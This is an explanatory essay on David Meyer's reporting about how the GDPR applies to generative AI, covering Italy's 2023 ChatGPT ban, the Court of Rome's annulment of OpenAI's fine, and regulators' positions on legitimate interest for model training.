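# David Meyer's reporting on generative AI and European data protection law

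## David Meyer and the conflict he described in 2018

David Meyer is a Berlin-based journalist who covered technology regulation for the American business magazine Fortune. Fortune's *David Meyer* page lists him as a former writer on its Europe team who has also worked for Politico Europe, the technology site ZDNet and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a professional body for people who manage privacy compliance. Until September 2024 he wrote most of the opening essays in Data Sheet, Fortune's daily technology newsletter. His digital rights primer, *Control Shift* (2017), examines the technology disputes of its day in terms of fundamental rights. *Book Review* (2018), published by SCL, a society of technology lawyers, noted the book's strong focus on privacy.

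From 2018 to early 2025, Meyer reported on a conflict between machine learning, which improves with more data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with data about people. He described the conflict in Fortune on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply and four and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What the GDPR requires

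The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs the processing of personal data. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", with no exception for information that is already public. Processing includes nearly anything an organisation can do with such data, such as collecting, storing, altering, disclosing or erasing it. The duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 3, they also apply to a company with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people there.

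A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the controller's "legitimate interests", unless the person's rights outweigh them. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals such things as political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

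A controller must follow the principles in Article 5 whatever its legal basis for processing data. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not later process it in a way incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what those purposes need, and storage limitation limits how long the controller keeps it in identifiable form. Transparency requires the controller to be open with people about the processing, and accuracy requires it to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that is wrong. People can demand a copy of the data a company holds on them under Article 15, have errors corrected under Article 16, and have data erased under Article 17 on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. The company normally has a month to respond.

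Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority to enforce these rules. Under Article 58, it can demand information, order corrections or erasure, impose fines, and ban processing permanently or temporarily, as Italy's authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead under Article 56, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The European Data Protection Board brings the national authorities together and issues common opinions.

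### How personal data gets into a language model

*Generative AI and Data Protection* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, divides the life of a language model into three stages, and the GDPR can apply at each. In the first, the developer collects text, mostly by scraping websites. In the second, training, software splits the text into short fragments called tokens, and the model repeatedly estimates which token comes next in a passage. The training procedure compares each estimate with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its estimates, to make the right token more likely. In the third stage, the finished model uses the same calculation to answer a user, one token at a time. The finished model is a very large array of numbers, with no separate record for each person that someone could look up and correct.

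Personal data enters training sets through web pages, which are full of it. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, names biographies as a common source. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the hits by hand to see how many were genuine. They estimated that it contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and roughly 280,000 phone numbers. Not all of these are personal data in the legal sense. For example, the European Commission says a company's general "info" address is not.

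Models can reproduce some of this personal data. Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each of 483 verified items. It completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses. Even the smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7% of all items. An ordinary user would seldom have the original preceding text, and the Pythia models, chosen because their training data is open, are small by current standards. But larger models seem to memorise more. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters on facts about 200 individuals and found that memorisation rose with the size of the model and with the person's presence on the web.

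### The article of 25 May 2018

Before any of those measurements existed, Meyer (2018) predicted in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem* that artificial intelligence was about to hit "a major blockage", the GDPR. He based the article on an interview with Lilian Edwards, then a law professor at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Meyer himself argued briefly that machine learning systems improve by consuming more data and combine it in ways their makers do not fully understand, and that the GDPR imposes five duties that are hard to reconcile with this. He listed the duties and asked readers whether they saw the problem.

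Edwards had already worked out much of the answer with Michael Veale, then a doctoral candidate at University College London. Their 2017 law review article, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, described repurposing data as the fundamental idea behind machine learning and big data analytics. The table lists Meyer's five duties with the provisions they summarise and the features of machine learning that make those duties hard to meet.

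| Duty in Meyer's list | GDPR provision | What strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the data is for and use it for nothing else | Article 5(1)(b) | Developers find new uses for data they already hold, as when a bookseller's records become a system for selling advertisements (Edwards and Veale's example) |
| Collect and keep only what the purpose needs | Article 5(1)(c) and (e) | More data gives better results, so companies gather all they can and keep it |
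| Tell people what data the company holds and what happens to it | Articles 13 to 15 | Training blends many sources, and the model keeps no separate record for each person |
| Alter or delete data on request | Articles 16 and 17 | Deleting an item from the training set does not remove what the model has already learned from it |
| Explain the logic of automated decisions | Articles 13 to 15, with Article 22 | The system derives its logic from data, and no programmer wrote it down as rules |

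Meyer's summary is stricter than the law in places. The GDPR forbids new uses of personal data only when they are incompatible with the purpose the data was collected for, and Article 6(4) sets out how to judge compatibility. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

The legal argument in the article is almost entirely Edwards's. She told Meyer that big data was "completely opposed to the basis of data protection", and her point about consent follows from purpose limitation. Consent is lawful only if people know what they are consenting to, and a company that mines data to discover uses for it cannot tell them in advance. Edwards and Veale had gone further and called consent a "debased currency" because of long privacy policies and manipulative screen layouts. They had also pointed out that companies might collect just as much data on the basis of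 contracts or legitimate interests. Meyer mentioned other justifications only in passing, giving the example of providing core services, and did not name legitimate interest, which AI companies would later use to justify most of their training.

Edwards was concerned that companies could infer sensitive data. A company that holds only ordinary customer records may still use them to work out someone's sexuality or politics, and the stricter rules then apply. Meyer wrote, without attributing the point to Edwards, that people then have to give explicit consent. Explicit consent is one of ten exceptions in Article 9. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which matters a good deal for text scraped from the web. For a commercial developer, Meyer's simplification may not mislead much, because according to *Generative AI and Data Protection*, language models have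 little chance of meeting any of the exceptions.

Edwards's third argument addressed companies that say they hold no personal data because they have anonymised it, as they often do. She replied that anyone who combines enough datasets "can re-identify almost everybody", and that data which allows a company to single a person out is personal data. Recital 26 of the GDPR does mention singling out, but as one of the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A theoretical chance of re-identification is not enough, so whether data is personal depends on the facts of each case more than her quotation suggests.

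The quotation about explanation needs the most care. Edwards told Meyer that people cannot see how a machine learning system reaches a decision because it is not rule-based software, though she added that she was working with researchers trying to build explainable systems. Around the same time, Edwards and Veale (2018) wrote in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that meaningful information about a system's logic was "more technically possible than commonly thought", but they worried that explanations would give people the illusion of a remedy. They had also argued in 2017 that the supposed right to explanation was narrow, since it covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) argues instead that Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions,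 which amounts to a right to explanation whatever one calls it. Meyer stated the duty to explain as settled law, but specialists still disputed it in May 2018.

### What carries over to generative AI

The first two duties pose a greater problem for a chatbot than for the systems Meyer had in mind. His list fits a company that collects data from people and tells them why. The developer of a language model mostly takes text from people it has never dealt with, for a product whose uses nobody can list beforehand. Edwards objected in 2018 that people could not give informed consent, but a developer that scrapes text cannot even ask everyone for consent, and does not try. Article 14 also weakens the duty to inform them, because it waives individual notice where that would take disproportionate effort.

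Her point about inference also still holds, since language models can deduce sensitive traits from public text that never mentions them. The re-identification Edwards described involved joining datasets until a person could be identified, whereas Subramani and colleagues got addresses directly from a single trained model. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), existing law does not directly answer whether the information inside such a model is personal data. Meyer came closest to this problem in a sentence of his own near the end of the article. He wrote that if a machine learning system is full of personal data, the company must be able to pull that information out, alter it and limit its use, but he did not ask whether anyone knew how to do this.

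The duty to explain decisions matters less for chatbots, because answering a question about someone does not usually count as making a decision about them under Article 22. A bank that used a chatbot to decide loan applications, however, would face the conflict Meyer described.

The article never mentions systems that make things up. Its examples are bots that pick up human speech patterns, cars that recognise objects and banks that detect fraud, and in each the danger is what a company learns from real data. The five duties do not include the accuracy principle, and correction appears only as something a person may request. A model that invents a crime and attributes it to a living person raises a different problem, because there may be no false record for the company to correct.

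### Reading Meyer's work

Fortune files Meyer's news articles and newsletters under different labels. The news articles mostly relay the positions of regulators, companies and campaigners, while the newsletters give his own judgment. Fortune's *David Meyer* listing for 22 May 2023, for example, has a news story under "Tech" about Meta's record $1.3 billion privacy fine and a piece under "Newsletters" about what would happen next. The 2018 article falls somewhere between the two. It is a news feature with a clear thesis and a single expert, and no company or regulator responds to her. Meyer also worked in privacy himself, and a speaker biography from that year, *David Meyer*, calls him a "journalist and privacy consultant".

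Other journalists also wrote some of Fortune's coverage of AI and privacy. Meyer's last article on Fortune's *GDPR* page is dated 25 February 2025. Dave Smith wrote the story that March about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing his children, and Andrew Nusca wrote the one in November 2025 on whether the EU would relax its privacy rules. The newsletter's bylines need checking too. In Fortune's *Data Sheet* archive, Meyer's run of essays ends on 13 September 2024 and Nusca's begins three days later, and colleagues such as Jason Del Rey and Jessica Mathews wrote occasional editions before that. Fortune also ran news-agency reports on these events, which do not indicate Meyer's views.

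## Italy's block on ChatGPT and the question of who can enforce the law

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, almost five years after Meyer predicted that AI would hit a "major blockage" in the GDPR. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. In 2026 a court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, because Ireland's regulator had become responsible for supervising the company before the Garante finished its case.

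### The order of March 2023

*OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint, call for European regulators to step in* (Meyer, 2023), published on 30 March, reported on two campaigns against ChatGPT. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, had filed a complaint under US consumer law, asking the Federal Trade Commission to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models until safeguards were in place. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) had called on EU and national regulators to investigate but had not made a formal complaint. Niko Härting, a Berlin technology lawyer, told Meyer there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

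The next day, Meyer (2023) reported in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy laws* that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He listed four grounds: OpenAI did not tell users, or the people whose data it trained on, what it was doing with their data; it had identified no legal basis for the processing; ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people; and OpenAI had no system to check that users were over 13, the minimum age in its own terms. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy but said that it believed it complied with the GDPR and that it wanted its AI to learn "about the world, not about private individuals".

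Meyer misreported the deadline when he wrote that OpenAI had 20 days to comply with the ban or face fines. According to the Garante's press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done to comply. The ban itself took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order, as the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, explained in its summary.

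Meyer also left out a data leak. On 20 March, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The press release, also available as CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, also mentions subscribers' payment information. OpenAI's later fine was partly for failing to report the leak to the Garante.

The rule on inaccurate data, which Meyer called "a relatively obscure provision", is one of the core principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, alongside purpose limitation and data minimisation, and breaking it can bring the regulation's higher level of fines. He may have meant that the rule had attracted little attention, and he was right that it would be a new legal obstacle for systems that routinely produce false information. He was also right to be unsure whether ChatGPT had to stop providing information about Italians as well as stop serving them. The press release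 referred to "Italian users' data", but the order, as the Observatory summarised it, covered everyone in Italy.

Meyer noted that European privacy regulators rarely ban something at the moment they open an investigation into it. He thought the urgency reflected "a sense of panic" about powerful AI, and pointed to the two campaigns and to an open letter of 29 March in which Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced models. This was his own interpretation in a news story, and he quoted nobody at the Garante to support it. The Garante's order is dated 30 March, the day of BEUC's appeal, so the appeal is unlikely to have prompted it. OpenAI later told the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) that the Garante had stepped in after press reports of the leak. The general alarm may have made the Garante bolder, but the leak ten days earlier is a simpler explanation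 for the timing.

### How large the fine could have been

Meyer correctly gave the maximum fine as €20 million (about $22 million at the time) or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Article 83 of the GDPR bases the percentage on revenue from the previous financial year and halves both limits for some violations, including failure to report a data leak.

According to OpenAI documents that Fortune had seen, the company expected revenue of less than $30 million in 2022 and more than $1 billion by 2024. Four percent of $30 million is $1.2 million, so the €20 million limit applied in 2023, which was at least 73% of the revenue expected for 2022. The 4% limit applies instead once revenue exceeds €500 million, or about $550 million at Meyer's exchange rate. On revenue of $1 billion, it is $40 million. The maximum fine was therefore far larger relative to OpenAI's revenue in 2023 than it would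 be once the company had grown. The €15 million fine that the Garante eventually imposed was below the limit on either revenue figure.

### The return of ChatGPT and the European task force

On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a series of changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, listed the main changes: OpenAI added information about its training data to its website, gave EU users a form to object to the use of their data, and introduced an age check at sign-up. Screenshots shared by Italian users showed a button asking them to confirm their age, which a child could also press. The Garante had also ordered OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, and later found that OpenAI had not done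 so.

Even so, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical about Europe's record, credits the ban with bringing about concrete changes within weeks to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

Other countries' regulators had also begun looking at ChatGPT, and on 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to help them exchange information and coordinate. Härting's prediction held in that the task force could not order or fine anyone. Its May 2024 report gave only preliminary views because the national investigations were still under way. The task force said that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for complying with the GDPR, or excuse a breach by saying that compliance was technically impossible. It considered warning users that answers might be wrong useful,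 but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. By then, the privacy group noyb had complained to Austria's regulator about false output.

### OpenAI's office in Dublin

The national regulators could all act at once, each enforcing the GDPR on its own territory, because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU. It had appointed a representative there, but a representative does not count as an establishment.

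Under the one-stop shop, a company with an EU establishment deals mainly with one lead authority. People can still complain to their own country's authority, but the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If the lead authority does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. The final decision applies across the EU.

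In September 2023, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. In *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it*, published in that day's Data Sheet, Meyer (2023) wrote that without a European headquarters, OpenAI could be "sued over privacy issues anywhere in the EU". He mentioned a new complaint in Poland and earlier trouble with the authorities in Italy and Spain, and thought it "better to officially set up shop in one place and deal with everything there". He added that Ireland's regulator was "generally quite friendly to Big Tech". An OpenAI executive had said that Dublin would not be the European headquarters, but Meyer thought the nine job openings there, including a privacy program manager, a privacy software engineer and a senior lawyer, showed what the company had in mind.

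Meyer's explanation needs two corrections. The one-stop shop applies only to regulators, so people can still sue a company in the country where they live under Article 79. To qualify for it, a company needs only a single EU establishment, not a headquarters in the ordinary sense. OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the Italian order. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the company's lead regulator.

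### The fine and its annulment

The Garante was by then well advanced. On 26 January 2024, three weeks before the Irish recognition, it had formally notified OpenAI of suspected breaches. It heard the company's defence that spring. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which it announced on 20 December, imposed the €15 million fine and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had:

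- failed to report the leak of March 2023 to the Garante;
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began;
- given people inadequate information about what it did with their data;
- launched without a system for checking users' ages;
- not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

This list omits inaccurate output, one of the four grounds for the 2023 ban. The Garante had kept responsibility for the breaches it considered to have ended before 15 February 2024 and sent Ireland its file on those it considered ongoing. The judgment does not specify the ongoing breaches, but inaccurate output is the most likely candidate, since ChatGPT still produced it.

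OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court's full reasoning became public on 28 May.

Judge Damiana Colla accepted that the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an EU establishment partway through a case, so she relied on a 2019 opinion that the European Data Protection Board issued at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Under that opinion, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The opinion is not binding, but she treated it as an authoritative guide. The Irish recognition came in February 2024 and the Garante's final decision in November,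 so the Garante should have sent the whole case to Dublin.

The Garante had argued that this rule covers only continuing breaches, relying on a statement in the opinion that the question arises "mainly" with such breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the statement as a remark about which cases are most common, since, according to the opinion, a company's establishment can change during a breach only if the breach lasts some time. She also objected on practical grounds that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was over, a court would have to examine the breach before deciding who was allowed to examine it. One company could then face several authorities over the same events, as had happened here.

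The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the breaches should apply. Colla replied that the rules had not changed, since the GDPR had applied throughout. The new fact was that OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. She added that other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland. The case also did not fall under any of the exceptions that let a national authority act alone, such as those for cases that affect people in only one country or that need urgent provisional measures.

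Colla upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not examine the other nine. She therefore did not decide on the legal basis for training, the age checks or any other alleged breach. Some early accounts blurred this, including one by the Cross-Border Data Forum, which wrote the day after the ruling that it overturned "the substance" of the Garante's decision. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) correctly reports that the court annulled the decision in full, but the law firm lists the case among its client successes, so "landmark" is one side's description. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the ruling as a procedural defeat for the Garante that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That is fair about the fine, but the judgment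 does not prevent Ireland from examining the same conduct.

In March 2026 the Garante could still challenge the ruling, but no appeal had become public by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends its timeline of the case with the annulment. The Garante says on its website that it has "temporarily removed" the decision.

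### One lead regulator, or a choice of regulator?

The strongest criticism of the judgment comes from Christakis and Monga (2026), who argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could hear it. A lead authority's powers come from the company's establishment on its territory, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland in 2022 and 2023. They fear that nobody can now punish OpenAI for breaches at ChatGPT's launch that ended before it had one. A dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga warn that, on the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat any pending fine by setting up an EU establishment in time.

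Under the 2019 opinion, the new lead authority continues the case, which partly answers the question. But an opinion cannot give a regulator powers that the GDPR does not, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. Their alternative is to make jurisdiction depend on whether a breach is over. That is clear for a failure to report a leak within the GDPR's 72 hours, which is over once the deadline has passed, but much harder to judge for training without a legal basis if the company goes on selling the model.

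The general argument for a single lead authority is consistency. Without one, companies face what ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* calls a "free-for-all", in which every national regulator can act alone. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the Garante's approach undermined the uniform application of the law and gave the regulator too much discretion. A lead authority can also benefit the public, because the Garante could protect only people in Italy, whereas an Irish decision covers the whole EU.

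The argument against this arrangement is that companies can choose their regulator. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* attributes Dublin's popularity largely to Irish taxes, but also notes the regulator's reputation for leniency. Recital 36 of the GDPR limits this choice somewhat. It says that a main establishment should involve real management decisions about the use of data, so an office in name only should not be enough. Colla took the Irish recognition as given. She did not examine how much OpenAI decided in Dublin, and she made no finding about why the company had set up there when it did.

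The record only partly supports Meyer's remark that the Irish regulator is friendly to large technology companies. Four months before he made it, the regulator fined Meta a record $1.3 billion, though only after the European Data Protection Board required a fine. PPC Land reports that in an earlier case against WhatsApp, other authorities objected to the Irish draft decision and the Board insisted on a higher fine, which came to €225 million. By mid-2024 Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines, more than any other EU country. According to noyb, companies had paid only 0.6% of Ireland's fines by September 2025, but much of the rest was under appeal in court, so the figure is weak evidence of leniency.

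National authorities also keep some powers. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, Italy could still impose an urgent ban for up to three months on a company that Ireland supervises. The one-stop shop does not cover the ePrivacy rules on electronic communications and access to people's devices. In late 2026 the Garante fined Meta €805 million, and Panetta argues in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive* that the fine shows these rules are enforceable in their own right. The ePrivacy rules would be of limited use against a company that collects its training data from public websites.

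### What Ireland has done since

The Data Protection Commission is not publicly known to have opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI, but it has opened one over another company's AI product. In February 2026 it began a large-scale inquiry into the social network X, after reports that users could get its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

Most of the Data Protection Commission's published work on AI is less formal. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from its inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them in Europe. The process can prevent harm that a fine would only punish years later, but it does not produce a ruling on what a company has already done, which the Garante sought.

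On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. After discussions of this kind, the companies committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR and said it would take further action where necessary. The statement does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them.

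## Whether companies may train models on Europeans' personal data

When the Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine, it left open whether the company had a legal basis for training its models. The large AI developers have mostly relied on legitimate interest, which does not require consent. Meyer (2024), in *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*, called legitimate interest the "vaguest legal basis allowable" and wrote that companies use it because none of the others applies.

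He was largely right about text scraped from the web. A developer cannot ask everyone for consent or rely on a contract with them, and the GDPR's other grounds, apart from legitimate interest, do not fit a commercial product. A social network, however, can ask its own users for consent. "Vaguest" is also a fair description of legitimate interest, because the GDPR has no closed list of interests that qualify. But a company that relies on this ground has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, which a company with valid consent does not.

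### Meta, X and Google in 2024

*Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy* (Meyer, September 2024) groups three cases. European authorities had halted the rollout of Meta's AI assistant and made Elon Musk's X stop training its chatbot Grok on European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission was investigating Google. Meyer was right that all three involved the GDPR, but his wording is sometimes stronger than the record supports.

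Meyer wrote in a newsletter that Meta "was ordered to stop" training on the data of Facebook and Instagram users without their consent, but the Irish regulator had issued no order. Meta decided to pause its plans after talks with the regulator, which welcomed the decision in June 2024. Meta said the regulator had asked for the delay. A week after the newsletter, Meyer wrote that Meta had paused following complaints from privacy activists. Without an order, the regulator did not have to give legal reasons that Meta could challenge in court, and it remained unresolved whether Meta could legally train on the data without consent.

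The regulator went further with X, asking the Irish High Court in August 2024 for an urgent order, the first time it had used that power. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), X agreed to stop using personal data from EU users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, remarked that X had not introduced protective measures until months after the processing began, and had not extended them to all users at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that the court struck out the case on 4 September after X made its undertaking permanent.

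Meyer later wrote that X "had no legal basis under the GDPR" for using the posts. That was the regulator's concern, but the court never ruled on it, and in August the regulator was still examining whether X had complied with the law. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. The undertaking was also narrower than Meyer's newsletter suggests, since it covered only about three months of data.

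The Data Protection Commission (2024) said its Google inquiry would examine whether the company had met any duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, before processing personal data to develop its language model PaLM 2. The inquiry does not directly concern the legal basis for training. Meyer wrongly described the assessment as due before Google deployed the model, rather than before the processing. He did recognise that the case was limited, calling it "relatively beige" because PaLM 2 was already out of date and it was unclear what Google might have to stop doing. More than two years later, no decision in the inquiry is publicly known.

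### The complaint about inconsistent regulators

In *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* (19 September 2024), Meyer reported on an open letter from technology and industrial executives, including Zuckerberg, the heads of Spotify and Stripe, and leaders of the steelmaker Thyssenkrupp and the tyre-maker Pirelli. The executives called European regulation "fragmented and inconsistent" and asked for faster, clearer decisions that would allow AI training on European data.

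Meta said that national authorities had given conflicting guidance on training, and that they had singled it out when many other companies also trained on public internet data. Max Schrems, whose group noyb had filed the complaints against Meta, agreed only about the guidance. He told Meyer that the company was "absolutely right" about the conflicting views, and added that some of the authorities' guidelines showed a basic misunderstanding of how language models work. The activists still maintained that Meta had no secure legal basis, and that people who joined Facebook years ago had not signed up to have their posts used for AI training.

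Meyer gave some reason to doubt the letter's wider claims. Ericsson, whose chief executive had signed it, declined to tell Fortune about any problems of its own. Meta said an assistant was not worth launching in Europe if it could not learn European idioms, knowledge and culture, but X and LinkedIn had kept offering AI there without that training. In the UK, which still has an almost identical law, Meta had resumed its rollout after promising an easier opt-out, though without full approval from the regulator.

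### The opinion of December 2024

Ireland's regulator had its own reason to want a common answer, because it was handling complaints about several companies' models. On the day the X case ended, it asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on when training and using a model involves personal data, and how to assess a developer's legal basis. The Board published its opinion that December. Like the 2019 opinion that the Court of Rome relied on, it does not bind the courts.

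The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, subject to a three-part test that Meyer described. First, the company needs a "clear and precisely articulated" reason for using the data, and a hypothetical future use does not qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary for that purpose. Third, the rights of the people concerned, including privacy and freedom of expression, must not override the company's interest. The Board gave two examples that could pass, training a conversational agent to assist users and deploying an AI tool to protect a network from cyberattacks, but said that each case depends on its facts.

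If a developer scraped data unlawfully, that could undermine its claim to a legitimate interest in training on the data, and so expose the developer to a fine. A company that deploys someone else's model is also at risk, because it is expected to check whether the developer trained the model on lawfully processed data. The opinion could therefore affect many companies besides AI developers. A bank or hospital that buys a model has little way of inspecting the training data, so it would have to press the developer for evidence that developers have so far been reluctant to give.

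The position may change if the model is anonymous, which in Meyer's summary means there is no significant likelihood that anyone could extract people's personal data from it. Regulators can check a company's claim of anonymity by studying reports of code reviews and a theoretical analysis of its measures against re-identification. Meyer observed that the big companies tend not to claim anonymity. A possible reason is that models can reproduce personal data, as Pythia models did in experiments when they completed real email addresses from their training data. If a model cannot be brought into line with the GDPR, regulators can go as far as ordering its deletion.

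Meta welcomed the Board's recognition of legitimate interest but complained that regulators had taken months to approve what the industry had proposed at the start of the year. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Meta, X and Google, called the opinion a step towards legal certainty. Its policy manager, Claudia Canelles Quaroni, still wanted more clarity and a practical framework, and suggested that companies would lack the confidence to launch their services fully in Europe. Tom West of the rights group Privacy International thought much of the opinion described what companies "should have been doing anyway". He wanted regulators to keep the option of deletion.

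### Applying the test to a chatbot

A company that copies much of the public web to train a general chatbot can cite the Board's example of a conversational agent as a purpose that may qualify. Privacy advocates reply that models such as OpenAI's GPT series are too general to have a purpose in the required sense, because their developers had no specific use in mind and people keep finding new ones after release. The Board's example supports the company, at least for the chatbot. If the company later sold the same model for screening job applicants, it would probably have to justify that use separately.

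Necessity is harder to show. The company can argue that a model learns language from huge amounts of varied text, and that names and biographies appear throughout it. That is a good argument for using web pages, but it does not justify taking every page. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published as a consultation draft in July 2026, lists ways to collect less. A developer can define precisely what it wants, filter out certain categories of data, skip sites that clearly oppose scraping, and replace some real data with synthetic data. A company that could easily have done these things and did not would struggle to show that it needed everything it took. OpenAI says it filters out websites that aggregate large volumes of personal information.

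The company must then show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The Data Protection Commission notes that these rights matter particularly when the person is a child. Scraping makes the test harder to meet because, as the EDPB points out, people often do not know it is happening. Meyer reported the Board's concern that a "sense of surveillance" could make people censor themselves. Developers can reduce the harm. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to refuse requests for private information and lets Europeans opt out of training. But an opt-out is little use to someone who does not know that a developer has their data, and West pointed out that removing a person's information from a trained model is virtually impossible.

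Whether the chatbot passes therefore depends mainly on how the company collected and filtered its data, and most developers disclose very little about this. Meyer thought the developers of the leading models were unlikely to have carefully minimised the data they used and given people proper notice. If he was right, many of those models would have trouble passing the test, even though the Board accepts their legal basis in principle.

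### Meta's return to training

Meyer thought the opinion might give Meta enough clarity to launch new AI services in Europe. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, before it had trained on European users' posts, although it had earlier maintained that launching without such training was not worthwhile. On 27 May it began training on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with the assistant. It did not ask for consent but let people object through a form.

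Four days earlier, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne had refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction. After a summary examination, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It saw no less intrusive way for Meta to achieve its aim as effectively, and it took into account that Meta was using public data and that users could object. The ruling is preliminary and comes from a single national court, but it directly supports the industry's reading of the law. It is much less helpful to companies that scrape the web, because Meta could notify its own users and scrapers usually cannot notify the people whose data they collect.

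### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU lawmakers may settle part of the dispute by amending the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. A new Article 88c would clarify when a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and use AI. The safeguards in the Commission's text include greater transparency and an unconditional right to object, according to a Council of the EU paper. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must each adopt a position before they negotiate the final law.

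The Council at first rejected the idea. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor had supported it in February 2026, provided it came with safeguards. But Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service, reported that a draft of 15 April explicitly opposed it, under a headline saying the Council had "definitively" closed the door. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a further compromise in May also left the provision out. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft included the provision again, now as Article 88bis.

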